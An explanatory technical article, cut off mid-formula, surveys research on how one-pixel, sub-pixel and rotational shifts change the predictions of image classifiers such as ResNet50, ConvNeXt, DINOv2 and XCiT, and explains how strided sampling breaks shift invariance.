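# Why sub-pixel shifts and small rotations change image classifiers' predictions, and whether this shows that models fail to track the physical world

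## What should a classifier do when the image moves slightly?

An image classifier is a program that gives a picture one label, such as "golf ball" or "Tibetan terrier", from a fixed list. Today's strong classifiers are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on millions of numbers, called weights, that are set by training on labelled examples. Much of the research uses ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories.

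A person still sees a golf ball when the camera moves slightly sideways, and designers long expected networks to be just as stable. In the 1980s Kunihiko Fukushima built the neocognitron, an ancestor of many current designs, and claimed that shifting a pattern did not affect the network's final response at all. *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (Azulay and Weiss, 2018) cites this claim but reports that, in some tests of modern networks, changing a picture's position or size by a single pixel changed the top label almost 30 per cent of the time.

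Some researchers see such failures as engineering faults that better sampling inside the network would fix. Others think they occur because networks rely on real patterns in the data that people do not use, and others take them as a sign that a model does not track the objects it labels. Each view assumes some standard for how a classifier should respond when an image moves. The obvious standard, that nothing should change, is nearly right.

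### Pictures and the programs that label them

A digital picture is a grid of pixels, each stored as one number, or three if the picture is in colour. Each element of a camera's sensor adds up the light that falls on its small area, and the total becomes one pixel (Hanrahan 2007, lecture notes on computer graphics). The grid samples a scene that has no grid of its own, and detail finer than a pixel survives only as part of an average.

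A classifier maps this grid to a list of scores, one for each label. The label with the highest score is the top-1 prediction. Many networks accept only pictures of 224 by 224 pixels. In the usual ImageNet procedure, software resizes the photograph to 256 by 256 and then cuts a 224-pixel window out of it.

Convolutional networks slide small grids of weights, called filters, across the picture. At each position the network multiplies the filter's weights by the pixels underneath, adds the products, and passes the sum through a nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The results form a feature map, a new grid with high values where the picture resembles the filter. Later layers apply filters to these maps in the same way, and most networks shrink the maps along the way by keeping only every second position, which is called a stride of 2. Many designs end by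 averaging each map over all positions and computing the scores from the averages. The network uses the same filter everywhere because a pattern can mean the same thing wherever it appears. Dive into Deep Learning's textbook chapter *From Fully Connected Layers to Convolutions* gives the example of a whisker. Sharing filters also greatly reduces the number of weights. Without it, connecting a one-megapixel greyscale picture to a modest layer of 1,000 units would require a billion weights.

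Vision transformers first cut the picture into square patches. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels gives 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. The network turns each patch into a list of numbers, called a token, and adds a code for the patch's position. Each later layer uses self-attention to update every token with information from all the others, weighted by how well the tokens match. An extra token collects information from the whole picture, and the network computes the scores from it. *Alias-Free ViT* (Michaeli and Soudry, 2025) points out that this design lacks convolution's built-in special treatment of neighbouring pixels.

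### Whole pixels, fractions of a pixel, and rotations

Away from the borders, a whole-pixel shift moves pixel values without changing them. A sub-pixel shift needs values at points the camera didn't sample, so software has to compute them.

Michaeli, Michaeli and Soudry (2023), in *Alias-Free Convnets*, make this precise. Take one row of pixels $x[n]$ with spacing $T$. Let $z(t)$ be a continuous signal that passes through every sample, so that

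$$x[n] = z(nT),$$

and that is band-limited, meaning that it contains no frequency above $1/(2T)$, or one full cycle in two pixels. The sampling theorem guarantees that only one such signal exists. Shifting the row by a distance $d$ means reading the same signal at displaced points:

$$x_d[n] = z(nT + d).$$

This is a shift of one pixel when $d = T$ and half a pixel when $d = T/2$. The same applies to a picture in two dimensions.

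Sinc interpolation computes $z$ exactly from an endless row of samples:

$$z(t) = \sum_m x[m]\,\mathrm{sinc}\!\left(\frac{t - mT}{T}\right), \qquad \mathrm{sinc}(u) = \frac{\sin \pi u}{\pi u}.$$

Each new pixel depends on every old pixel in the row. The method keeps all the detail below the frequency limit, but it leaves faint ripples beside sharp edges. Bilinear interpolation takes less computation and uses only the nearest neighbours. In one row, with $a = d/T$ between 0 and 1, the new value is $(1-a)\,x[n] + a\,x[n+1]$; in a picture it is a weighted average of the four surrounding pixels. A half-pixel bilinear shift also blurs the picture a little, so when a prediction changes after a bilinear shift, the blur may be part of the cause.

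Cameras ordinarily produce sub-pixel shifts. Suppose a phone takes a photograph 4,032 pixels wide and software reduces it to 256 pixels for the network. Each input pixel then covers 15.75 sensor pixels, so if the scene moves by one pixel on the sensor, the network's input moves by 1/15.75, or about 0.06, of a pixel. The input moves by a whole number of pixels only when the scene moves by a multiple of 63 sensor pixels. Michaeli and colleagues note more generally that when a camera moves continuously past a scene, the image rarely shifts by a whole number of pixels.

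Rotation brings in fractions of a pixel too. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, describe a rotation by an angle $\theta$ about the centre of the picture, followed by a shift $(\delta u, \delta v)$, as moving the pixel at $(u, v)$ to

$$(u',\, v') = \big(u\cos\theta - v\sin\theta + \delta u,\;\; u\sin\theta + v\cos\theta + \delta v\big).$$

In an image 224 pixels on a side, the midpoint of an edge is 112 pixels from the centre, so a rotation of 1 degree moves it by $112 \times \sin 1°$, or about 2 pixels. The corners move by about 2.8 pixels, a point halfway between the centre and an edge moves by about 1, and the centre does not move. A small rotation therefore shifts points slightly and differently across the image, and almost every pixel lands between grid positions. Engstrom and colleagues compute the new pixel values by bilinear interpolation.

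### When the move destroys information

Suppose a camera photographs black and white stripes, each exactly one pixel wide. If the stripes line up with the sensor, a row of the picture is 0, 1, 0, 1. If the camera moves by half a pixel, every sensor element collects half a black stripe and half a white one, so the row becomes 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, which is uniform grey. Neither a classifier nor a person can recover the stripes from that grid. The stripes are exactly at the limit of one cycle in two pixels, where the picture depends on how they line up with the sensor.

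McGreivy and Hakim (2022), in *Convolutional layers are equivariant to discrete shifts but not continuous translations*, give a milder case. An edge with pixel values 0, 0, 1, 1 becomes 0, 0, 0.5, 1 after the scene moves by half a pixel. They then apply a small edge detector, which doubles the difference between neighbouring pixels, subtracts 1 and sets negative results to zero. The detector responds to the first row but outputs only zeros for the second. The edge is still in the data, and a detector with a lower threshold would have found it. But McGreivy and Hakim also conclude, more generally, that no system working on pixels can follow every continuous movement of a scene exactly, because sampling discards information.

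This does not contradict the proof by Michaeli and colleagues that their network is exactly stable under sub-pixel shifts. Michaeli and colleagues shift the signal $z$, which the pixels determine completely, whereas McGreivy and Hakim shift the scene before the camera samples it.

So two views of one scene can carry different information, which may justify different predictions. In ordinary classification, though, this justifies few changes of label. A terrier that fills half the frame spans more than a hundred pixels, so a half-pixel shift leaves nearly all the evidence of its breed in place, and the label should stay the same. A changed prediction is easier to justify when the task is to detect stripes on a distant shirt, because even a small shift can change whether the stripes show up in the image.

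### What happens at the borders

Any shift also leaves a gap at one side of the image that has to be filled. Experiments use three conventions for filling it, and results under one may not hold under another.

In a cyclic shift, pixels that leave on one side reappear on the other, so a row $a, b, c, d$ becomes $d, a, b, c$. The shift keeps all the original pixels and adds no new ones, which makes it convenient for proofs. But no camera shifts an image this way, and in a natural photograph the wrap-around creates a seam where the two sides meet.

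A crop shift moves a window over a larger picture. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) prefer it because it imitates a camera turning slightly about its optical centre. They resize each picture to 256 pixels, cut out a 224-pixel window, and move the window by one pixel. The crop loses one column of pixels at one edge and gains one at the other, with no interpolation. Each column is less than half a per cent of the pixels. They test only pictures in which the labelled object is fully visible in every crop, because otherwise the label could change when the object was missing.

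An embedded shift moves a small picture inside a larger blank canvas. In one of their tests, Azulay and Weiss shrink a photograph until its shorter side measures 100 pixels, place it at random on a black canvas of 224 by 224 pixels, and then move it by one pixel. Both versions contain the whole photograph. However, a small photograph in a black frame looks odd, and the networks were seldom trained on such images. Azulay and Weiss acknowledge this, and in a variant they fill the canvas with colours that continue the photograph's borders.

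### Invariance and equivariance

Chaman and Dokmanić (2020), in *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks*, state the usual expectation flatly: a classifier's output should be invariant to small shifts. Write $\tau$ for a shift. A function $f$ is invariant if

$$f(\tau x) = f(x),$$

so that the output stays the same. It is equivariant if

$$f(\tau x) = \tau f(x),$$

so that the output moves in step with the input. A classifier needs invariance in its final scores, but its feature maps need only equivariance. If a map merely slides when the picture slides, then its average over all positions does not change, and neither does any score computed from that average.

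When the input to a layer with a stride of 2 moves by two pixels, the output should move by one position. A one-pixel move should shift the output by half a position, so a whole-pixel shift in the input can become a sub-pixel shift inside the network. Zhang (2019) argues in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* that ordinary networks handle these shifts badly because of aliasing, the distortion that comes from sampling fine detail too coarsely.

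Azulay and Weiss distinguish between full and partial invariance. A fully invariant system gives the same output for any pattern and its shifted copy, even if the pattern is unlike its training data. One example is a classifier that uses only an image's power spectrum, which measures how strongly each frequency is present regardless of where. A partially invariant system gives the same output only for patterns that resemble its training data. An example is a support vector machine, an older type of classifier, trained on shifted copies of its examples. Its answers are stable when those examples are shifted, but may not be stable for new ones. Both kinds of system can give stable answers on typical photographs, so testing on such photographs cannot distinguish them.

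Full invariance is a stronger guarantee than partial invariance, but not obviously a better goal. The power spectrum discards information about where things are, and with it much of what distinguishes one shape from another. Partial invariance may be enough for a classifier given only photographs like those in its training set.

### Two ways to count failures

Let $f(I)$ be the top-1 prediction for a picture $I$, and $T(I, \Delta)$ the picture after a shift $\Delta$ from some stated set (the letter $T$ now stands for the transformation). Write $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ for a quantity that is 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Following the formulas of Shifman and Weiss,

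$$\text{consistency} = \mathbb{E}_{I,\Delta}\,\mathbf{1}\big[f(I) = f(T(I,\Delta))\big],$$

$$\text{worst-case robustness} = \mathbb{E}_{I}\,\min_{\Delta}\,\mathbf{1}\big[f(I) = f(T(I,\Delta))\big].$$

Consistency averages over pictures and randomly chosen shifts. Worst-case robustness counts a picture only if its prediction survives every shift in the set, so it can never exceed consistency. It can be much lower. Suppose the set holds the eight one-pixel moves (sideways, up, down and diagonal) and every picture changes its label under exactly one of them. Consistency is then 87.5 per cent and worst-case robustness is zero. Adding shifts to the set can lower the worst-case figure but never raise it, so the figure can't be interpreted without knowing the set.

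Neither formula measures whether the label is correct, so a program that answers "golf ball" to everything scores 100 per cent on both. Michaeli and Soudry therefore report worst-case accuracy, the share of pictures that a model labels correctly under every shift in a set. One of their sets holds all 169 whole-pixel shifts of up to six pixels in each direction. A label can also flip because two scores were almost tied, so besides counting flips, Azulay and Weiss record the average change in the probability that the network gives to its original top label.

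Other programs often use a network's representation, the list of numbers it computes before choosing a label. If the representation stays the same when the image shifts, so does the label, but the representation can also change without changing the label. Shifman and Weiss therefore use the representation to find the most similar picture among 1,300 others of the same class, and check whether a shift changes which picture is found.

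### Adversarial examples and the standard of correctness

Worst-case measures come from research on adversarial examples, inputs that someone chooses in order to make a model err. Engstrom and colleagues set two conditions for such an input: the classifier gives it a different label from the original, and the two pictures look similar. Since nobody has a formula for "look similar", most earlier work replaced it with a numerical limit on pixel-wise perturbation, usually an $\ell_p$ norm:

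$$\|x - x'\|_p = \Big(\sum_i |x_i - x'_i|^p\Big)^{1/p} \le \varepsilon.$$

For $p = \infty$, the norm is the largest change in any one pixel. Pictures that are close enough in this sense look alike, but pictures that look alike can be far apart, because the norm compares the values at each fixed position and doesn't account for movement.

If a 224-by-224 greyscale picture is black (0) on the left half and white (1) on the right, shifting it sideways by one pixel changes one column of 224 pixels from one extreme to the other. The $\ell_\infty$ distance between the original and the shifted picture is 1, the largest possible, and the $\ell_2$ distance is $\sqrt{224}$, about 15. Changing the brightness of every pixel by 0.03 gives distances of only 0.03 and 6.7. If the picture instead has alternating black and white vertical stripes, each one pixel wide, the same shift flips every pixel, and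 the $\ell_2$ distance reaches 224, the maximum for pictures of this size. Protection against small pixel-wise changes therefore does not guarantee protection against shifts.

Goodfellow, who coined the term "adversarial examples", calls the contest in which an attacker may change an image only within a fixed norm limit a toy game. He considers it useful for basic research because the original label carries over to nearby pictures. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) prefers to define an adversarial example as an input that an attacker has designed to cause a mistake, whether or not it succeeds. The input doesn't have to be similar to an existing picture or made by changing one slightly. By this definition, a chance movement of the camera doesn't produce an adversarial example even when it flips the label. Azulay and Weiss's one-pixel tests don't produce them either, because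 they apply a predetermined kind of move to each picture without searching for one that fools the network.

Goodfellow also insists that mistakes be judged against correct behaviour rather than human opinion, since people fall for optical illusions and their labels are only the best available approximation to the truth. When an accidental shift changes the top label, at least one of the two labels is wrong, provided the object remains in view and the categories exclude one another. On a hard picture, both may be wrong. If two pictures look identical to a person, that is good evidence that one label fits both, but it does not show which label is correct.

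## How often does a shift of a pixel or less change the prediction?

In most tests that slide a crop window over ordinary photographs, a one-pixel shift changes the top label of 2 to 7 per cent of the pictures when the shift isn't chosen to cause an error. The figures of 30 or 40 per cent in the literature are also correct, but they come from tests that place small pictures on a blank canvas, or that count changes in the representation when an adversary picks the shift.

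### Four one-pixel procedures

By 2019, Azulay and Weiss had tested six pretrained convolutional networks, three from the software package Keras (VGG16, ResNet50 and InceptionResNetV2) and three from PyTorch (VGG16, ResNet50 and DenseNet121). They showed each network 1,000 randomly chosen ImageNet pictures and altered each one by one pixel in four ways.

One procedure crops a random square from the photograph, following a scheme that developers use in training, and resizes it to 224 by 224 pixels. It then repeats this with the square one pixel further along the diagonal. If the square moves before the resizing, a one-pixel move of a 448-pixel-wide square shifts the network's input by only half a pixel, so some of these shifts may be smaller than one pixel. Two other procedures shift the embedded picture, one on the black canvas and the other on the filled one. The last leaves the embedded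 picture in place and enlarges it from 100 to 101 pixels.

In the PyTorch networks, the crop shift changed the top label of 6.1 to 6.8 per cent of the pictures, and the embedded shift on black changed 18 to 20 per cent. The Keras copy of VGG16 was a little steadier, at 5 and 11 per cent, but the Keras copy of ResNet50 was much less steady, at 14 and 29 per cent. The rate of nearly 30 per cent that made this work known comes from small embedded pictures and Keras networks. ResNet50 with PyTorch's weights gives 20 per cent on the same test. With 1,000 pictures, a measured rate of 6 per cent is uncertain by about plus or minus 1.5 percentage points. This could account for the differences among the three PyTorch networks, but not for the gap between 6 and 14 per cent for the two copies of ResNet50. Training evidently matters as well as architecture, so a failure rate for ResNet50 should be quoted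 with the copy tested.

The prediction changes more often when the embedded picture is smaller. Azulay and Weiss varied the picture's size while keeping the canvas and the one-pixel change the same. When the picture nearly filled the canvas, at about 220 pixels, the prediction changed roughly 10 per cent of the time. At about 100 pixels, it changed roughly 30 per cent of the time for the more modern networks. They attribute the rise to how little the small pictures resemble the training images.

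Near-ties could inflate these rates. If a network gives "Tibetan terrier" a probability of 0.41 and another breed 0.40, a change of 0.01 is enough to flip the label, whereas in another picture the probability may fall from 0.95 to 0.55 without any flip. Azulay and Weiss's check on this is the mean absolute change,

$$\text{MAC} = \mathbb{E}_I\,\big|\,p_c(I') - p_c(I)\,\big|, \qquad c = f(I),$$

where $I'$ is the altered picture and $p_c$ the probability of the label that came top for the original. In the PyTorch networks this was about 0.04 for crop shifts and between 0.06 and 0.09 for embedded shifts on black.

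An average change of four percentage points is large for a shift that people cannot see, and it makes it unlikely that the probabilities barely moved and only near-ties flipped. But the average covers all 1,000 pictures, so it doesn't show that the pictures whose labels flipped were the ones whose probabilities moved most. Some of the flips were surely near-ties.

### Shifts that stay within one pixel

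Most of these tests moved pictures by whole pixels. In 2023 Michaeli and colleagues tested shifts of a fraction of a pixel on ConvNeXt, a convolutional network from 2022. For their baseline, they retrained the network with convolutions that wrap around at the borders, to suit cyclic shifts, and changed nothing else. A random whole-pixel shift changed 5.2 per cent of its predictions, and a random half-pixel shift 8.0 per cent.

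They also let an adversary choose from a set of shifts that never exceed one pixel in either direction:

$$T = \left\{\left(\tfrac{m_1}{n_1}, \tfrac{m_2}{n_2}\right) : 1 \le m_i \le n_i \le 12\right\}.$$

The fractions $m/n$ take 46 different values between 1/12 and 1, so the set contains $46^2 = 2{,}116$ shifts. ConvNeXt labelled 82.1 per cent of the unshifted pictures correctly, and 77.8 per cent correctly under every shift in the set. So for at least one in 19 of the pictures that the network labels correctly, some shift of a pixel or less makes it give a wrong label.

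Allowing much larger shifts lowered accuracy only a little further. When Michaeli and colleagues allowed whole-pixel shifts of up to 31 pixels in each direction, worst-case accuracy was 76.6 per cent. Shifts of up to one pixel had already caused more than three quarters of that loss. The comparison is rough, because the wide set has only 961 shifts and a larger set gives the adversary more chances to find an error. With half-pixel steps over the same range, which makes 3,969 shifts, worst-case accuracy fell to 73.7 per cent.

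### Changed labels and changed neighbours

In 2024 Shifman and Weiss returned to crop shifts, using only whole pixels, and also tested encoders trained on very large collections of images. An encoder is a network that outputs a representation for other programs to use. The encoders included DINOv2, which was trained on images without labels, and OpenCLIP, which was trained on two billion images paired with text. To get labels from DINOv2, they added a linear classifier, a single layer that computes a weighted sum of the representation for each label.

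A random one-pixel shift changed DINOv2's label for 2.4 per cent of the pictures and OpenCLIP's for 5.6 per cent. When an adversary could choose the shift, the figures rose to 6.6 and 14.6 per cent. Part of the gap between the models may come from how Shifman and Weiss obtained the labels, since they assessed OpenCLIP's accuracy by a vote among similar pictures and not with a linear classifier.

In the same experiment, Shifman and Weiss found far higher rates of change in the representation, which they assessed with their nearest-neighbour search. With DINOv2, a random one-pixel shift changed the retrieved picture in 15.2 per cent of cases, and an adversarially chosen shift changed it in 37.6 per cent. For OpenCLIP the figures were 18.0 and 43.0 per cent. Their abstract reports a significant change in the representation for approximately 40 per cent of the test images, which could be mistaken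 for the rate of wrong labels. That figure is nearly six times DINOv2's label-change rate under worst-case shifts and nearly sixteen times its rate under random shifts.

How much does a changed neighbour matter? Let $r$ be the representation of the original picture, $a$ that of its nearest neighbour and $b$ that of the runner-up, and let the shift change $r$ by $\delta$. If nearness means ordinary distance, $b$ overtakes $a$ when

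$$2\,\delta\cdot(b-a) \;>\; \|r-b\|^2 - \|r-a\|^2.$$

The right-hand side is $a$'s lead over $b$. If that lead is tiny, a tiny $\delta$ is enough for $b$ to overtake $a$, and close runners-up are likely among 1,300 pictures of one class. The retrieval test therefore has the same near-tie problem, and it has no measure like the mean change in probability to resolve it.

In one example from Shifman and Weiss, DINOv2's probability for "golf ball" changed drastically as the crop moved a few pixels sideways across a photograph of a golf ball. But the 38 per cent is best read as the share of pictures for which an adversary can change the result of a fine-grained search, not as a measure of how far the representation moves.

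Shifman and Weiss define the random and worst-case rates over the same set of shifts. Dividing the random rate by the worst-case rate therefore gives the average share of shifts that change the label, among pictures whose label changes under at least one shift. For DINOv2's labels this is 2.4/6.55, or about 37 per cent. Most pictures keep their label under every one-pixel shift, but a small group changes label under more than a third of them on average, so an attacker would not need to try many shifts on a picture from that group.

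ResNet50 changed its label under 5.5 per cent of random one-pixel crop shifts, close to the 6.1 per cent that Azulay and Weiss found for their PyTorch copy with other pictures and a different way of cropping. ConvNeXt-L, a large network trained on ImageNet in the ordinary way, changed its label at rates of 2.1 per cent for random shifts and 5.7 per cent in the worst case. Given that the test used only 1,000 pictures, these rates are about the same as DINOv2's. In this experiment, DINOv2's much larger training collection did not make it visibly more stable than ConvNeXt-L.

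Longer shifts changed predictions more often. At nine pixels, random shifts changed DINOv2's label 4.1 per cent of the time, and an adversary could change it for 15.8 per cent of the pictures. The adversary could also change the nearest neighbour for 73 per cent of them.

### Half-pixel steps in a transformer

In 2025, Michaeli and Soudry applied the fractional-shift tests to vision transformers. As baselines they trained two unmodified XCiT networks, transformers whose attention layers compare features across the whole picture instead of comparing patches with one another. They shifted the pictures cyclically and computed the new pixels by sinc interpolation. The larger network, XCiT-Small, labelled 82.0 per cent of ImageNet's test pictures correctly. It kept its prediction under 91.4 per cent of random whole-pixel shifts and 89.8 per cent of random shifts on a half-pixel grid. The smaller,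 XCiT-Nano, was 70.4 per cent accurate and kept its prediction under 83.7 and 82.0 per cent of these shifts, respectively.

In the worst case, XCiT-Small's accuracy on the half-pixel grid dropped from 82.0 to 71.3 per cent. It would be wrong to conclude that half a pixel costs eleven points. The grid is

$$T_{\text{half}} = \left\{\left(\tfrac{i}{2}, \tfrac{j}{2}\right) : -6 \le i, j \le 6\right\},$$

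so the adversary could move the picture by up to three pixels in each direction, and 49 of the 169 positions on the grid involve no fractions at all. Whole-pixel shifts of up to six pixels, again with 169 positions, gave almost the same result, 70.9 per cent. Nor does the random figure belong beside DINOv2's 2.4 per cent. It comes from shifts on a half-pixel grid, for which Michaeli and Soudry do not state a maximum distance, while the DINOv2 figure is for a single pixel.

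On ImageNet, fractional shifts changed the predictions of both XCiT networks and ConvNeXt slightly more often than whole-pixel shifts did. That pattern didn't hold when Michaeli and Soudry trained XCiT-Small further on smaller datasets. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories of small pictures, the network kept 89.6 per cent of its predictions under half-pixel shifts and 87.4 per cent under whole-pixel shifts. The figures were 96.3 and 95.4 per cent on Stanford Cars, where the task is to tell car models apart, and 98.5 and 98.4 per cent on CIFAR-10, which has ten broad categories.

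How often the prediction changes depends more on the dataset than on the kind of shift. Predictions change more often on the datasets where accuracy is lower. Accuracy was 98.2 per cent on CIFAR-10, 92.6 per cent on Stanford Cars and 85.6 per cent on CIFAR-100. This pattern would be expected if predictions change mostly when the network has little basis for choosing between two labels, but three datasets are too few to establish that.

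### Could the borders or the interpolation be to blame?

All of these tests alter the picture as well as moving it, either at the borders or through interpolation. A sceptic could say that the networks react to these alterations and would be stable if the picture only moved.

No single side effect can explain all the results, because each is missing from at least one test that still produced failures. Shifting a crop by whole pixels involves no interpolation and no seam. It also needs no invented pixels if the window stays inside the original picture, as *Detecting Overfitting via Adversarial Examples* (2019) notes for ImageNet classifiers generally. In Shifman and Weiss's set-up, the 224-pixel window has 32 pixels of room in each dimension. Blur cannot explain the failures under sinc interpolation, but ripples might, because the seam of a cyclic shift is the kind of sharp edge that produces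 them.

For that reason, Michaeli and Soudry also ran a test with neither a seam nor a canvas. They kept a one-pixel margin of the original photograph around the input, so that real parts of the scene entered at the edge when the picture moved. They shifted it in steps of a sixth of a pixel, up to one whole pixel, using bilinear interpolation. The ranking of the networks depended on the kind of shift. A plain vision transformer lost more accuracy than any other network under crop shifts, but under these bilinear shifts it was more stable than XCiT, Swin and CvT, three transformers that borrow features from convolutional networks.

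Michaeli and colleagues used a different control on ConvNeXt. They added an eight-pixel black border to each picture and moved it by up to eight pixels, so that nothing left the frame or wrapped around. The unmodified network was about one point more accurate than a repaired version on ordinary pictures, but more than four points less accurate under the largest set of shifts.

The strip that changes at the edge in a crop shift is harder to dismiss, since no crop shift can avoid it. Its share of the effect can be estimated with the repaired ConvNeXt, whose output provably stays the same under cyclic shifts. Write $\tau x$ for a picture after a one-pixel cyclic shift. The crop-shifted picture is then

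$$x' = \tau x + e,$$

where $e$ is zero everywhere except in the row or column that has just entered the frame. For the repaired network $f(\tau x) = f(x)$, so if $f(x')$ differs from $f(x)$, only the new strip can be responsible. Shifman and Weiss tested this network alongside the others. Random one-pixel crop shifts changed its label for 0.95 per cent of the pictures, against 3.9 per cent for the ordinary ConvNeXt of the same size. With an adversary choosing, the figures were 2.7 and 10.2 per cent. For nearest neighbours in the worst case they were 10.2 and 40.8 per cent.

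In each comparison, the repaired network has about a quarter as many failures as the ordinary one. If the new strip affects both networks equally, it accounts for about a quarter of the effect, and the movement itself accounts for most of the rest. This is only an estimate, because the repair also changes other things, such as how the network normalises its values. But it suggests the sceptic is partly right about crop shifts.

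Shifting the crop replaces a strip of the image, but the object stays inside every crop, so the new strip contains at most a sliver of background. If this change turns a correct label into a wrong one, the network has still made an error.

In some older tests, the object could slip partly out of the frame, and others left black borders that no photograph would have. *Modern Image Classifiers still degrade even under simple Translations*, a 2022 workshop paper, was designed to avoid both problems. (Its main title, *Lost in Translation*, is also that of a separate paper by Shifman and Weiss.) The 2022 paper uses ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet with outlines marking which pixels belong to the object. With these outlines, a program can search for a shift and rotation that makes the classifier err while the whole object stays in view and real scene fills the frame, zooming if necessary.

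Accuracy dropped consistently across a large set of classifiers, so the failures do not require missing objects or artificial borders. The drop does not give a rate for one-pixel shifts, because the search combines shifts with rotations and may add a zoom. Its results also belong with the worst-case figures, because it was a search for errors.

### Encoders released since 2025

All the networks in these measurements are designs from 2023 or earlier, including the XCiT networks that Michaeli and Soudry trained for their 2025 paper. There seem to be no published one-pixel tests of DINOv3 or SigLIP 2, two widely used encoders from 2025. Their accuracy alone would not show whether they are more stable than DINOv2, since the ConvNeXt-L that matched DINOv2's stability was slightly less accurate.

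The closest recent result also concerns DINOv2. *What DINO saw* (2026) includes a test of segmentation, the task of labelling every pixel of a picture. The test shifts the picture cyclically, extracts DINOv2's features, shifts the features back, and passes them to a simple classifier. The quality score is the area where the predicted and true regions overlap divided by the area of their union, averaged over categories. It hardly changed, from 0.762 to 0.760.

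This result is encouraging for DINOv2 but is weak evidence about one-pixel shifts. DINOv2 computes one set of features for each patch of 14 by 14 pixels, so rolling the features back undoes the shift exactly only if the picture moved by a whole number of patches. Such a shift moves the patches without changing their contents, whereas a one-pixel shift changes the contents of every patch. The score is also an average, so it can stay level while some pixels' labels change from right to wrong and others from wrong to right.

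### The measurements side by side

The last column of the table mixes two kinds of result. Some tests count changed outputs, while others measure accuracy before and after an adversary chooses the move. "Fixed" means the move was set in advance.

| Source | Model | Shift | Fixed, random or worst case | Label or representation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azulay and Weiss | ResNet50 (PyTorch) | Crop, 1 pixel | Fixed | Label | 6.1% changed |
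| Azulay and Weiss | ResNet50 (Keras) | Crop, 1 pixel | Fixed | Label | 14% changed |
| Azulay and Weiss | ResNet50 (PyTorch) | Embedded on black, 1 pixel | Fixed | Label | 20% changed |
| Azulay and Weiss | ResNet50 (Keras) | Embedded on black, 1 pixel | Fixed | Label | 29% changed |
| Michaeli and colleagues | ConvNeXt | Cyclic, half-pixel | Random | Label | 8.0% changed |
| Michaeli and colleagues | ConvNeXt | Cyclic, 1/12 to 1 pixel each way | Worst case | Label | Accuracy 82.1% to 77.8% |
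| Shifman and Weiss | DINOv2 | Crop, 1 pixel | Random | Label | 2.4% changed |
| Shifman and Weiss | DINOv2 | Crop, 1 pixel | Worst case | Label | 6.6% changed |
| Shifman and Weiss | DINOv2 | Crop, 1 pixel | Random | Representation (nearest neighbour) | 15.2% changed |
| Shifman and Weiss | DINOv2 | Crop, 1 pixel | Worst case | Representation (nearest neighbour) | 37.6% changed |
| Shifman and Weiss | OpenCLIP | Crop, 1 pixel | Random | Label | 5.6% changed |
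| Shifman and Weiss | OpenCLIP | Crop, 1 pixel | Worst case | Label | 14.6% changed |
| Shifman and Weiss | OpenCLIP | Crop, 1 pixel | Random | Representation (nearest neighbour) | 18.0% changed |
| Shifman and Weiss | OpenCLIP | Crop, 1 pixel | Worst case | Representation (nearest neighbour) | 43.0% changed |
| Michaeli and Soudry | XCiT-Small | Cyclic, half-pixel grid | Random | Label | 10.2% changed |
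| Michaeli and Soudry | XCiT-Small | Cyclic, half-pixel grid, up to 3 pixels each way | Worst case | Label | Accuracy 82.0% to 71.3% |

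## Why does the architecture not guarantee stability?

A network that slides the same filters over a whole picture and then averages the results provably gives the same scores when the picture shifts, as long as it keeps every position at every layer. Almost all classifiers in use discard some positions, which breaks the proof and explains much of their instability.

### Convolution followed by averaging

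Let $r(x)$ be the value of a feature map at position $x$. Azulay and Weiss call the map convolutional if shifting the picture by $\delta$ shifts the map by the same $\delta$. The shifted picture then gives the map $r(x-\delta)$, and

$$\sum_x r(x-\delta) = \sum_x r(x),$$

because both sides add up the same numbers in a different order. The average is this total divided by the number of positions, so neither the average nor any score computed from it changes.

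Stacking layers with a stride of 1 preserves this property because each filter computes the same weighted sum at every position, and ReLU, the usual nonlinear function, replaces negative numbers with zero wherever they occur. The argument holds for any weights and any picture, even random weights and pure noise, so this is full invariance in Azulay and Weiss's sense. When they trained a small network without strides on CIFAR-10, its predictions were exactly stable, even for picture sizes that never occurred in training.

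The proof covers whole-pixel shifts and assumes that the map loses nothing at the borders, which is true if the shift is cyclic and the filters wrap around too. The practical obstacle to removing strides is computation. ResNet50 reduces a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, or 50,176 positions, to maps of 7 by 7, or 49 positions. Without strides, each of its last maps would hold 1,024 times as many values.

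### What a stride leaves out

Azulay and Weiss give the example of a detector that responds only when part of an object, such as an eye, lies exactly at the centre of the area the filter covers. Its map is 1 at the eye's position and 0 everywhere else. A stride of 2 keeps only the even positions, so the kept values add up to 1 when the eye is at position 10 but 0 when it is at position 11. In the second case, later layers get no information about the eye from this detector.

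A little algebra extends this to any map. In one row, the total over the even positions is

$$\sum_{x\ \text{even}} r(x) = \frac12\Big(\sum_x r(x) + \sum_x (-1)^x\, r(x)\Big).$$

A one-pixel shift leaves the plain sum unchanged and reverses the sign of the alternating sum, so the sampled total changes by exactly the size of the alternating sum. That sum measures how strongly the map's values alternate from one pixel to the next. It is as large as the response for the eye detector and close to zero for a map that varies gently.

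A network's total stride is the product of its layers' strides. ResNet50 halves the width and height of its feature maps five times, so its total stride is 32, and the architecture guarantees exact invariance only when the image moves by a multiple of 32 pixels in both directions. That is 1 in 1,024 whole-pixel shifts. Azulay and Weiss put the total stride of InceptionResNetV2 at 60, which reduces the guarantee to 1 in $60^2 = 3{,}600$ shifts. The label usually stays the same under other shifts too, but the architecture doesn't ensure it. Specialists in signal processing had long known this. Azulay and Weiss quote a 1992 paper in which Simoncelli and colleagues warned that a system built from convolution and subsampling can't be translation-invariant in the literal sense, except for shifts that are multiples of its subsampling factors.

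The effect is easy to see in a very small network. In *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs*, Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier of handwritten digits with a pooling layer, which reduces each block of the map to one value, before the global average. When they shifted the digits, accuracy with blocks two pixels wide peaked at shifts of 2, 4 and 6 pixels and fell in between. With blocks three or four pixels wide, the peaks moved to multiples of that width. Losing content at the borders could not produce peaks whose spacing matches the block width.

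### When sampling loses nothing

A stride is harmless if the positions it keeps determine the ones it drops. Azulay and Weiss call such a map shiftable. Formally, a map is shiftable if, for every position $x$,

$$r(x) = \sum_i B(x - x_i)\, r(x_i),$$

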